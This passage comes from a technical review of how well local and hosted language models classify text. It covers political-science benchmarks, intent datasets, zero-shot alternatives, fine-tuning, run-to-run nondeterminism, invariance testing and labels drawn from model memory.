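On simple classification tasks outside sentiment, an open-weight model that fits on a laptop does almost as well as the best hosted models, but it falls somewhat behind on complicated ones. Hilbig measured the difference in May 2026 on 34 tasks from political science, such as spotting uncivil tweets, working out a statement's stance towards Donald Trump and sorting manifesto sentences by policy area. Every model classified the same texts, 500 per task except in three tasks that had about 300.

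He ran five open models with 14 to 31 billion parameters on a MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory, mostly in compressed versions that store each weight in about 4 bits. Four hosted models labelled the same texts.

| Model | Where it ran | Mean F1 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | hosted | 0.668 | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | hosted | 0.660 | 77.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | laptop | 0.648 | 77.0% |
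| DeepSeek V4 Pro | hosted | 0.647 | 77.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | laptop | 0.639 | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | hosted | 0.632 | 74.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | laptop | 0.629 | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | laptop | 0.608 | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | laptop | 0.593 | 74.4% |

The accuracy figures exclude one task that allows several labels per text. F1 is lower than accuracy mainly because it gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Even the best model disagreed with the reference label on more than one text in five.

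Claude's lead of 0.020 over Gemma 4 31B is probably real, since resampling the tasks gives a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.038. GPT-5.5's lead of 0.012 over Gemma could be chance. Hilbig also compared the best hosted model with the best local one on each task. The hosted model led by 0.015 on average, and a local model matched or beat it on 9 tasks. Luck accounts for some of those nine, because he chose each side's best model by the same scores he then compared, and he had five local models to choose from but only four hosted ones.

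The set-up slightly favoured the hosted models. Their providers' software forced answers into the required format, while the local models had only an instruction in the prompt. This mattered little, because almost every answer was usable. The two OpenAI models also reasoned before answering and the local models did not, which may have mattered more.

The main drawback of running models locally is that they are slow. Gemma 4 31B took about 29 minutes to label 500 texts and Gemma 4 26B took about 7, so 100,000 texts would take roughly four days with the first and one day with the second. At the prices Hilbig lists, labeling 100,000 texts would cost about $430 with GPT-5.5 and $24 with GPT-5.4 nano. If the texts may be sent to an outside provider, the cheap hosted model is therefore a serious alternative to running one on a laptop.

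Putting ten texts into one prompt saves time, but it can make many of the answers unusable. It made the local models between 1.2 and 1.9 times as fast, and Gemma 4 26B finished 500 texts in 4 minutes instead of 7. But the 72% of unusable answers mentioned earlier also came from that model in batches, when it sorted Mexican freedom-of-information requests by topic. Only seven of the 170 combinations of local model and task had failure rates of 5% or more, and Qwen3-30B-A3B accounted for six of them. Hosted models can fail this way too. GPT-5.5 failed on 68% of news reports about protests with ten per prompt and on 40% with twenty. Batch size alone would not have predicted that pattern, so anyone who wants to use batches has to test them on the hand-labelled sample first.

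### Sorting requests by intent

In July 2026, Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 open models, ranging from 135 million to 9 billion parameters, on eight English intent datasets. Each prompt listed all the label names, without descriptions, and asked for only the label. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles.

Averaged over six groups of datasets, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had the highest accuracy, 66.0%. The more useful finding is that a small instruction-tuned model beat larger untuned ones. Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions rather than merely continue text, and it differs from fine-tuning on labelled examples of the task. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, reached 63.2%, higher than untuned models more than twice its size, such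 as Qwen2.5-7B (60.0%) and Mistral-7B-v0.3 (56.5%), and it needs less than half their memory.

All seven models that appear in the ranking both with and without instruction tuning scored higher with it, by 1 to 10 points. But on the voice commands alone, four of the seven did worse with it. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fell from 69.4% to 62.4%. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the overall leader, scored 62.2% on these commands, behind ten other models. The top five on these commands scored between 68.6% and 71.8%, and paired tests found no significant differences among them. A ranking averaged over other people's datasets can therefore help you draw up a shortlist, but choosing a model from it requires testing on your own texts.

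The most common error for 21 of the models was labelling a request to play music as a question about music. The researchers suggest putting a definition of each label in the prompt, which may be an easy fix.

The models in this study are old. The newest date from early 2025, and some, such as GPT-J and Pythia, are several years older and never had instruction tuning. On average, the 41 models got 38.8% on Banking77 and 46.8% on CLINC150. In the Bonn study by Deußer and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B got 77.4% and 88.8% on the same datasets.

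Most of that gap comes from differences in model size and test method rather than progress. The averages include tiny models, some of which scored zero, and Qwen3.8-27B has three times as many parameters as the largest of the 41 models. The Bonn team read the probabilities of answer codes, so every answer was a valid option, and it added a description where a label's name was ambiguous. Ganesh and colleagues used only the first 500 test texts of each dataset. The Bonn team used 3,076 and 5,500 texts and gave the models an extra option for requests that fit no intent.

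The best of the 41 models is a fairer comparison. It reached 70.8% on Banking77 and 83.6% on CLINC150, 5 to 7 points below Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma-4-E4B, a 2026 model with 8 billion parameters, scored lower in the Bonn study, with 67.0% and 68.3%. Picking the best of 41 models favors lucky scores, but the 15-point gap on CLINC150 is too wide for luck alone. The answer codes may have hurt Gemma-4-E4B. With 151 options, it had to answer with a two-letter code, and a small model may struggle to connect such a code with a label far back in the prompt.

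Messages from real businesses were harder to classify than those in cleaner benchmarks. Three of the datasets come from the chatbots of Indian companies. The best model scored 76.0% for a seller of health supplements and 73.1% for a mattress shop, each with 20 intents, and 53.7% for a fantasy cricket site, which has 53 intents. All three scores are below the best score on CLINC150, even though that benchmark has 150 intents.

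### Languages, topics, harm and law

The models nearly solve some of the other classification tasks in the Bonn study and do very badly on others. The researchers counted a yes-or-no answer as "yes" when the probability of "yes" was at least 0.5.

| Dataset | Texts and labels | Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language ID | 10,000 texts, 20 languages | accuracy | 99.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
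| AG News | 7,600 news items, 4 topics | accuracy | 86.7% | 86.2% | 88.5% |
| SIB-200 | 41,820 sentences in 205 languages, 7 topics | accuracy | 80.0% | 76.1% | 81.5% |
| SMS Spam | 5,574 text messages, spam or not | F1 | 0.940 | 0.902 | 0.938 |
| ToxiGen | 940 statements, toxic or not | accuracy | 83.2% | 80.6% | 87.8% |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 messages to chatbots, toxic or not | F1 | 0.779 | 0.703 | 0.786 |
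| OpenAI moderation | 1,680 texts, 8 kinds of harm | mean AUPRC | 0.708 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Prompt Injections | 116 texts, attack or not | accuracy | 76.7% | 66.4% | 74.1% |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 1,607 clauses from terms of service, 8 kinds of unfair clause | micro-F1 | 0.582 | 0.302 | 0.499 |
| AGB-DE | 755 clauses from German consumer contracts, void or not | F1 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.204 |

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every possible cut-off, so it measures how well a model ranks texts regardless of the cut-off chosen. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of texts that belong to the category. Micro-F1 is a single F1 calculated from the total hits, misses and false alarms across all labels, so common labels count for more.

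Any of these models can tell which of 20 languages a text is in, and both open ones are good spam filters. The moderation results are weaker. If precision and recall were equal, Qwen's F1 of 0.779 on ToxicChat would mean that it missed about 22% of toxic messages and that about 22% of its flags were false. The test for prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a model with hidden instructions, used only 116 texts. The 95% interval for Qwen's score of 76.7% runs from about 68% to 83%, so its lead over Jev is too small to show that it is better.

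The low scores on unfair clauses come partly from the cut-off. As with GoEmotions, the models answered yes too often, and setting a separate cut-off for each kind of clause raised Qwen's micro-F1 to 0.757.

Model size matters more on these tasks than it did for sorting reviews into positive and negative. Gemma-4-E4B scores within a few points of Qwen on identifying languages, topics and spam, but far behind it on classifying kinds of harm and detecting unfair clauses. A small model that passes a test on an easy task may therefore still be unfit for a related moderation task.

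### Alternatives to prompting

Developers who have no labelled examples can do more than prompt a chat model. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared 38 models on 22 English datasets, without giving them any labelled examples from those tasks. Apart from plain encoders with no suitable training, which did badly, the models fall into four kinds:

- Entailment models are encoders that have learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The developer turns each label into a sentence, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive", and the model picks the one that follows best from the text.
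- Embedding models turn the text and each label's description into vectors, and the label whose vector lies closest to the text's wins.
- Rerankers come from search engines, where they score how relevant a document is to a query. Here the text serves as the query and the label descriptions as the documents.
- Prompted models see the labels as a multiple-choice question, and the program reads off the next-token probabilities.

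The table gives the macro-F1 of the best model of each kind, averaged over the datasets.

| Kind | Best model | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Prompted | Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Embedding | GTE-large | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Entailment | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

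The reranker keeps its lead over a prompted model of the same family and size, Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.66. The intent and emotion results are less reliable because they come from only three and two datasets, respectively. One of the intent datasets is about whether a social-media post was meant to offend, which is not what a support desk means by intent. Aarab also left out prompted models with more than 12 billion parameters, so the table doesn't show whether a current model with 27 or 31 billion would match the reranker.

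Below about 3 billion parameters, prompting is a poor choice. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 0.36, while the 0.6-billion-parameter reranker scored 0.61 and the similarly small GTE-large scored 0.62. In the middle range, scores depend on the model family. Qwen3-4B scored 0.65, but two other prompted models with 3 to 4 billion parameters scored 0.43.

A reranker processes the text together with each label, so with 77 labels it runs 77 times per text. An embedding model computes the label vectors once and then runs once per text. This helps explain why Aarab found that embedding models mostly gave the best balance of speed and quality. Larger ones were only slightly better. Qwen's embedding model scored 0.58 with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.59 with 8 billion.

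Developers who have labelled examples can also fine-tune a model. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether this helps when examples are few. The task was to detect offensive language in 3,289 Danish comments from Facebook and Reddit, 425 of them offensive. The researchers fine-tuned three small encoders. They also tested four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024, both as downloaded and after fine-tuning with LoRA. Each chat model got eleven differently worded prompts. The table shows F1 for the offensive label on two test sets, one with equal numbers of offensive and harmless comments and one with the natural mix, in which 13% are offensive.

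| Method | Half offensive | Natural mix |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging every comment | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Best fine-tuned encoder that did more than that | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Best chat model as downloaded | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Best fine-tuned chat model | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The first row is simple arithmetic, but it changes how to interpret the others. On the half-and-half test, the best chat model without fine-tuning hardly beat a program that flags everything, but on the natural mix it clearly beat that program and also beat the encoders.

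Fine-tuning appears to help a lot, but these figures are unstable. Each "best" result for the chat models is the highest of 44 combinations of model and prompt, on test sets with only about 43 offensive comments. The researchers also ran the experiment with the training share cut from 80% to 60% and a test set three times as large. Gemma with the plain yes-or-no prompt, which had scored highest at 0.84, dropped to 0.51. Gemma with a prompt that cast it as an expert moderator dropped from 0.62 on the natural mix to 0.00. Other combinations now scored highest, with 0.82 and 0.56. So small a cut in the training share can't explain a drop to zero.

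Training on the natural mix of offensive and harmless comments seems to have made some models inclined to label comments harmless. When prompted with the same plain question used in training, the fine-tuned Llama and Mistral caught none of the 43 offensive comments, although both had caught more than half before fine-tuning. Training on equal numbers of each kind and testing on the natural mix worked better in 61% of cases, and the best result rose to 0.70.

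The output format also caused trouble. When a prompt asked the models to complete a sentence, 86% to 98% of their answers were unreadable. The program counted these answers as "not offensive", and they made up 21.5% of all its "not offensive" labels.

Fine-tuning a chat model with a few hundred examples of the label that matters may or may not work, and the only way to find out is to test it on a separate test set. The fine-tuning that succeeded on Turkish reviews and financial news used thousands of labelled texts.

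### Signs that a task will be hard

Several features of a task can indicate in advance that a model will do poorly on it. Hilbig graded his 34 tasks by the number of labels in real use and the length of the instructions. On simple tasks, with one or two labels in real use and short instructions, the best hosted model and the best local one scored nearly the same, with average F1 scores of 0.740 and 0.735. On the most complex tasks, with at least eight labels in use or several labels per text, the averages fell to 0.605 and 0.555, a larger drop for the local model.

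Overlap between labels seems to matter more than the number of labels. On two tasks that classify snippets of text about protests, the best F1 was 0.965 for the form of the protest (7 labels) but 0.462 for what the protesters demanded (28 labels). A demonstration is easy to tell from a strike, but demands overlap. In the Bonn study, CLINC150 was easier than Banking77, despite having almost twice as many intents, because many of Banking77's intents are similar. Before testing a long list of labels, it helps to look for pairs that a new employee would mix up.

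Long labelling rules are also a warning sign, though the rules themselves may not be the cause of lower scores. Thirteen of Hilbig's tasks came with rules of 47 lines or more. Taking the best of the nine models on each task, the average F1 was 0.62 for these thirteen and 0.74 for the other 21. We can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the number of labels, because all but one of the long-rule tasks had at least seven labels and no short-rule task had more than five. People also write long rules because a distinction is difficult, and shortening the rules wouldn't make it easier. Long rules do make batching riskier. Six of the seven local combinations with high failure rates involved them.

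A model can have high accuracy and still do poorly on a rare category. In the task of finding populist sentences in Italian party manifestos, the best model was right on 90.4% of sentences, but its F1 for the populist ones was only 0.455. Precision also falls as a category gets rarer, even if the model's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. In the Danish results, Gemma's winning score of 0.84 corresponds to a recall of 86% and false alarms on about 19% of harmless comments. At those rates, if 13% of comments were offensive, only about 40% of its flags would be right. Adl Zarabi and colleagues cite an estimate that hateful posts make up 2% to 3% of a typical day on Twitter, and at that level about one flag in ten would be right.

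Accuracy drops in small languages even when the task is easy. Deußer and colleagues published results by language only for Jev. On the seven topics of SIB-200, it got 91% to 92% in the best languages and 19.6% in Santali, an Indian language, written in its own Ol Chiki script. Guessing would give 14%. Jev also tended to do badly on a reading test in the languages where it did badly on SIB-200, which suggests that the problem is the language and not the task. Both open models had slightly lower averages than Jev, so their results in such languages are unlikely to be much better.

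Medium-sized languages were less of an obstacle. Local models scored best of the nine models on Hilbig's Spanish and Italian tasks, although all nine did poorly on the Italian one. In Danish, replacing æ, ø and å with ae, oe and aa roughly halved Gemma's average F1 on the natural mix, from 0.486 to 0.258, while Qwen's rose slightly. The runs with replaced letters also had a lower limit on answer length, so the letters may not be the whole cause. The drop is still a reason not to replace such letters before classifying text.

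The worst results came where the label needs an expert's judgement. Whether a clause in a German consumer contract is void depends on statute and case law, which the clause itself doesn't contain. About 37 of the 755 clauses in AGB-DE are void, and Qwen3.8-27B flagged none of them. Its accuracy was still about 95%, so accuracy alone would be misleading here. Lowering the cut-off raised its F1 only to 0.179, so the model can barely tell void clauses from valid ones. The researchers tried only one prompt template and note that its wording may be partly to blame. A lawyer who wanted to use such a model would have to put the relevant legal tests for each type of clause into the prompt, then check a sample of the clauses the model passed as valid.

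## Checking that the label follows the text and nothing else

A classifier can label most of a test set correctly and still change its label because of irrelevant details, such as the order of the options or the name of the person complaining. It can also miss a word that reverses the meaning, such as "not". A test set rarely contains two texts that differ in only one respect, so its score seldom reveals either fault. To find these faults, testers can change one thing in a text or prompt, run both versions and compare the labels.

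Invariance tests check that the label stays the same when it should, for example when testers run the model again, reword the instruction, reorder the options, add typing errors, or swap a person's name, nationality or dialect. Directional tests check that the label changes in a known way after an edit such as negating the sentence, reversing who did what or removing the evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought both kinds of test from software engineering into language research, in a method called CheckList. The method also includes short, simple sentences with an obvious label, each of which checks one skill.

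### Building the pairs

Suppose a bus company wants to know how passengers feel about its drivers, and one message reads "The driver, Tomasz, was rude to my mother this morning." The feeling towards the driver is negative. Each row of the table changes one thing.

| Change | New version | Label should be |
|---|---|---|
| Run again | the same text and prompt | negative |
| Reword the instruction | "What does the writer feel towards the driver?" becomes "How does the writer regard the driver?" | negative |
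| Reorder the options | "positive, negative, neutral" becomes "neutral, positive, negative" | negative |
| Add typos | The driver, Tomasz, was rdue to my mohter this morning. | negative |
| Swap the name | The driver, James, was rude to my mother this morning. | negative |
| Change the dialect | The driver, Tomasz, were right rude to me mam this morning. | negative |
| Negate | The driver, Tomasz, was not rude to my mother this morning. | neutral or positive |
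| Reverse the roles | My mother was rude to the driver, Tomasz, this morning. | neutral or positive |
| Remove the evidence | The driver, Tomasz, spoke to my mother this morning. | neutral |

Someone should read every pair before using it, because a change can alter more than intended. A typo can produce a different word, and a new name may belong to a well-known person. Invariance tests can use any recent messages, because the tester only compares two outputs and doesn't need reference labels.

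Templates produce sentences faster. Ribeiro and colleagues filled patterns such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" from word lists. Four negations, five verbs and ten things make 200 sentences. These sentences are all alike, so it is worth altering real messages too.

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the label changed. Say the company tests 100 messages, and the model changes its label on 2 of them on a second run, on 4 after a name swap and on 9 after a rewording. The flip rates are 2%, 4% and 9%. For directional tests, the useful figure is the failure rate, the share of pairs in which the label did not change as it should have. If 12 of 100 negated messages keep the label "negative", the failure rate is 12%.

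The baseline is the share of labels that change when the model is run again on the same text. If 2% change on a rerun, about 2% will also change after a name swap that has no effect. If 4% of labels flip in a test of 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. That range includes the 2% baseline, so the name swap may have made no difference. Even with no flips in 100 pairs, the interval extends up to 3.7%.

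The direction of the flips matters too. Suppose the company extends the name test to 500 messages and finds 12 flips. If the model gave the harsher label to the Polish name in 11 of them, the company has found a bias, because a split that uneven has a 0.006 probability of occurring by chance. Six flips each way would suggest ordinary instability.

A classifier has to pass both kinds of test, because one that gives every text the same label passes every invariance test.

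CheckList's first results showed that a model with a good benchmark score can still fail often on particular kinds of sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the late-2019 versions of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's sentiment services, along with two encoders. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three services failed in 90% to 100% of cases. RoBERTa, which had 94.8% accuracy on SST-2, failed on 7.2% of those sentences but on 30.2% of sentences with a long aside between the negation and the praise. The commercial services also failed in 7% to 21% of cases when one place name was swapped for another. In a trial, developers who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those who did not, and found almost three times as many bugs.

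### Running the same text again

The simplest invariance test is to run a model several times on the same text and check whether the label changes. Megahed and colleagues ran 14 models five times each on 1,350 financial news articles, with the temperature at zero, to predict whether each article would have a positive or negative effect on the company's share price the next day. Twelve models gave the same label all five times on 88% to 98% of articles. The other two, small versions of DeepSeek-R1 that reason at length before answering, did so on 86% and 76%. The study's summary reports a narrower range of 90% to 98%.

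Some of the shortfall comes from unusable answers, which the researchers counted as disagreement. For 4.4% of the articles, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave no valid label in any of its five runs.

Labels can change even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token, because of rounding. A computer rounds each result to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

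Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a model can give the same text slightly different probabilities mainly because servers process several users' requests together in batches of varying size. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can slightly alter the probabilities for your text. Engineers often blame the many parallel cores of a graphics processor, which may finish in any order, but a server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice returns exactly the same numbers.

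*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these differences change the label only when the top two answers have almost the same score. A model that gives "negative" 0.97 will return the same label every time, but one that gives it 0.501 may not. A model that writes reasoning first has many more chances to diverge, because one changed early token can lead to a different argument. That may be why the DeepSeek models did worst.

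A private server doesn't fully remove the problem. Many servers save their computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when the next request starts the same way. This changes how many tokens the model processes at once, which changes the rounding. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect with requests sent one at a time, so that batches can't be the cause. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

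Software can force the additions to happen in the same order every time, but this slows the model down. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, has a mode that does this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that the speed tests ran without the saved prompt openings, so the figure doesn't include their effect. For most classification work, it is enough to run a few hundred texts three times, save the labels actually used, and have a person review the texts whose labels change.

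Fine-grained scores are less stable than labels. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis*, asked GPT-4o 100 times to score one restaurant review from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The reviewer loved the food but hated the noise and the price of the wine. The model answered 0.4 in 63 runs and 0.5 in 18, and the rest ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. A program that counted scores of 0.5 and above as positive would have labelled the review positive in 23 runs and negative in 77. Random sampling probably accounts for much of the spread, and GPT-4o is an old model, but any model is likely to score a mixed review close to a cut-off.

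A model can also give the same wrong label every time, so repeatability doesn't show that its labels are right. In the financial news study, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters was the most repeatable model, with identical labels on 98.4% of articles, but it matched the reference labels on only 82%. Its labels varied on only 1.6% of articles, so it must have given the same non-matching label all five times on about 16%. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters was less repeatable (93.6%) but matched the reference labels more often (88%). The reference labels came from a keyword program that looked at headlines and subtitles, so some of the larger model's non-matching labels may have been more accurate than the reference labels.

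### Rewording the rule

A tester needs texts with indisputable labels to measure the effect of wording alone. Sharma and colleagues released Typedbench for this purpose in October 2026. Its seven programs generate texts from templates. Each template has a list of facts, such as whether the customer has lost money, and the program calculates the label from those facts by a stated rule. The texts cannot have been in any model's training data.

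The hardest question is what priority a support ticket should have. A ticket starts at 0 if the customer only asks something or gives feedback, at 1 if the customer wants something done, and at 2 if the customer can't use the service or money is at stake. An angry customer adds 1 and a gold or enterprise account adds 1, so the highest priority is 4. In one example, an enterprise customer who can still log in asks for a new email address and angrily demands escalation, so the priority is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

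The researchers wrote the full rule and five paraphrases of it before the evaluation. They tested every model on the same 500 tickets with all six wordings and did not pick the best wording for any model. The table shows accuracy over these wordings and, for the typed-decision models, the flip rate between them. Gemma and Qwen are ordinary chat models, and the researchers read their answers from the probabilities of the option letters.

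| Model | Median accuracy | Worst and best wording | Spread | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 87.4% | 70.8% to 94.6% | 24 points | 21% |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 56.5% | 47.6% to 66.0% | 18 points | 34% |
| Kev, 4 billion | 44.6% | 38.2% to 52.8% | 15 points | 29% |
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 28.2% | 23.6% to 35.8% | 12 points | 35% |
| Laya, English version | 34.3% | 22.0% to 37.2% | 15 points | 40% |
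| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 64.0% to 71.0% | 7 points | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.1% | 33.2% to 58.4% | 25 points | – |

Changing only the wording moved Jev's accuracy by 24 points and that of the open Kev models by 12 to 18. But Jev also had the lowest flip rate of the typed-decision models. Accuracy misses some flips because it stays the same when a model switches from one wrong priority to another, and flips from wrong to right cancel flips from right to wrong. The smallest Kev and Laya also had little accuracy to lose, since always answering with the most common priority would score 34%. Jev was still more accurate with its worst wording than any Kev model with its best, and about as accurate as Gemma with its best. A test should report both the flip rate and the range of accuracy.

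The 500 tickets come from only 15 templates, so a wording that misleads a model about one template affects about 33 tickets at once. A fall of 24 points corresponds to roughly the tickets from three or four templates. Jev's mistakes are consistent with this explanation, since they were never more than one level off and came from rating simple requests as too urgent. With more varied tickets the spread might be smaller or larger, but it would still be worth testing several wordings.

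Wording mattered much less when the text contained a plain cue. Jev's flip rate was 0.3% on whether a customer was angry and 0.2% on whether an email was phishing, though the smallest Kev's flip rate on anger was 20%. Most of Jev's inconsistency came from the rule with several steps. A company could avoid some of it by asking the model only how urgent the issue is and whether the customer is angry, then looking up the account type in its own records and adding the numbers in code.

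Prompt wordings designed to mislead did more damage. One stated the rule and added that most tickets are routine, so 1 is the typical answer. People add such remarks to prompts with good intentions, but based on this test, they are probably better left out.

A fine-tuned encoder takes no instruction, so rewording one can't affect it. DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, scored 100% on these tickets after training on about 6,000 others. But the same templates produced both the training and test tickets, so this score doesn't show how it would do on real ones.

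### Typos, option order and negation

Sharma and colleagues also altered the tickets with typing errors, capitals, odd spacing and look-alike letters. The larger models were little affected. On 200 tickets, the biggest drop in accuracy on any question was 6 points for Jev and 5.5 points for the largest Kev, both on priority when the ticket was all in capitals. Kev with 4 billion parameters lost at most 2.5 points. The English version of Laya lost 30.5 points on choosing the right department for tickets in capitals, and an irrelevant closing remark, such as a P.S. about another company, lowered its accuracy by up to 15.5 points. An angry customer may well write in capitals, so anyone using a small encoder should test it on tickets in capitals.

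Option order had a small effect on most models. With six options in random order, the correct one should be first 16.7% of the time. Jev chose the first option 17.9% of the time and the Kev models about 18%, but Laya chose it 22% to 23% of the time. An accuracy score would not reveal that preference if the options always appeared in the same order.

Another invariance test is to ask a question alone and then together with others. Adding up to 20 questions to a request never changed a typed-decision model's choice of department, and changed at most 3% of its priorities. Chat models that answer everything in one reply may do worse. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) had four OpenAI models score a business plan from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, both one at a time and all together. Many scores differed by a few points between the two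 methods, and one of GPT-4o's differed by about 15.

In the directional tests, the researchers reversed the question instead of the text, asking whether the customer was calm instead of whether the customer was angry. This should turn every "yes" into "no". Jev and the two larger Kev models got 98% to 100% right on both versions of the reversed question. The smallest Kev got 91% when the question contained the word "NOT" and 52% when it asked whether the tone was "free of anger". The English version of Laya fell from 84% on the original question to 19% and 12% on the reversed versions, so it mostly answered as if the question had not changed. But Jev's accuracy on phishing fell from 99% to 76% when the question became whether it was safe to treat the message as genuine.

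Another useful test is to remove the right answer from the list. On 54 tickets, the researchers took out the correct department and offered "none of the above". The Kev models chose it in 93% to 98% of cases and the English version of Laya every time, but Jev chose it only 56% of the time. Jev was the most accurate model on most questions, but it often sent a ticket to a wrong department when the right one wasn't listed.

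### When the scoring is at fault

Some of the instability that researchers have blamed on models comes from the programs that score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 wordings of each prompt. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings when a program scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model instead read the full written answer and judged whether it meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 points to half a point. The rankings of four open models on that set also became more consistent, with the average correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

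The likely cause is that some wordings lead the model to begin with words such as "The answer is", which leaves little probability for the option letters. Such a wording could account for part of Qwen3.5-9B's 25-point spread on ticket priority, although every prompt there ended by asking for a single letter. It can't explain Jev's 24-point spread, because Jev returns a probability for every option and writes no text that a program could misread.

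A model's answers can also change with the wording while its accuracy stays stable. When Hua and colleagues had people check the answers, only 73% of the questions were right under all 12 wordings or wrong under all 12. On the other 27%, the wording decided whether the model was right, though the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. These questions had factual or mathematical answers, and sentiment has more borderline cases. A fault in the reading program will also affect the finished classifier if it reads answers in the same way. The remedy is to repair the program before measuring the flip rate.

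### Labels from memory

A model may base its label on what it learned about the subject in training instead of on the text. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this with the names of 995 people whose Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed of the past year. They put each name into short invented texts about an ordinary person, and made copies with other names, including an unrelated invented name matched for region and gender. Three hosted models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, had to label the person's occupation, age group, country and gender from the text alone, or answer that these could not be determined.

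When the text contradicted the famous person's life, for example by making a film star a plumber in Winnipeg, all three models followed the text and never gave the remembered label. When the text contained no relevant information, for example only that the person had joined a choir, Claude and Gemini correctly answered "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of these cases, age group in 14.9% and country in 6.8%, but never did so for the invented names. For example, it classified Sheryl Crow as an entertainer from a sentence about long walks and a vegetable garden.

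Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave to famous names without any support in the text, 354 (98.6%) were true of the celebrity, so a tester who looked up the facts would have marked them correct. A human labeller who recognized the name might have given the same unsupported labels. A tester can find the fault only by comparing the labels for a pair of texts, one with the famous name and one without.

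A sentence in the instructions warning that inaccurate labellers would be removed from the project raised the occupation figure from 17.0% to 25.7%, and the promise of a bonus for specific answers raised it to 29.3%. Adding such a threat to get more careful work may therefore produce more guesses.

Two simple remedies brought the effect to zero: adding a sentence to remind the model that the person might share a name with a celebrity and was not that celebrity, and replacing the name with "[PERSON]". The reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% in texts where a pronoun made the gender clear. Masking the name raised it to 100%. But masking relies on software that finds every name, and it would ruin a task that asks about a named person. For such a task, the tester can label a sample with and without the name and read the texts where the labels differ.

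A model might label a neutral report negative because the public dislikes the person it describes. Wang and Song studied leadership ratings of job applicants rather than sentiment. On profiles that contained only hobbies, a famous name added 0.28 points to Gemini's rating and 0.22 to GPT's on a scale of 1 to 10, although the GPT result was not statistically significant on the set held back for confirmation. Camuffo and colleagues found a similar effect when an older model compared two business plans. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as one plan's backer moved the result by 12 to 13 points compared with naming an unknown backer. A direct test for sentiment would be to replace a disliked politician's name with an invented one and check whether the label changes.

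### News whose outcome the model knows

Financial sentiment has a version of the same problem, called look-ahead bias. Suppose someone tests whether a model's sentiment labels predict share prices, using news from January 2023, and one article reports Silicon Valley Bank's results. The bank collapsed that March, and a model trained on later text has reports of the collapse in its training data. It may label the article negative because of the collapse, even if the article gives little reason to. The labels would then seem to predict prices very well in the test, but the advantage would vanish on today's news, because its outcome isn't in any model's training data.

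Repeating the test or rewording the prompt won't reveal whether a label depends on something the model learned in training rather than on the text. The cleanest safeguard is to use only articles published after the model's training data ends. Megahed and colleagues tested 14 models whose training data ended before 2025 on news from 5 January to 13 March 2025. They compared each label with whether the company's shares beat the S&P 500 index over the next trading day. Depending on the model, the labels were right 48% to 53% of the time, though they matched the news service's own sentiment labels 76% to 88% of the time.

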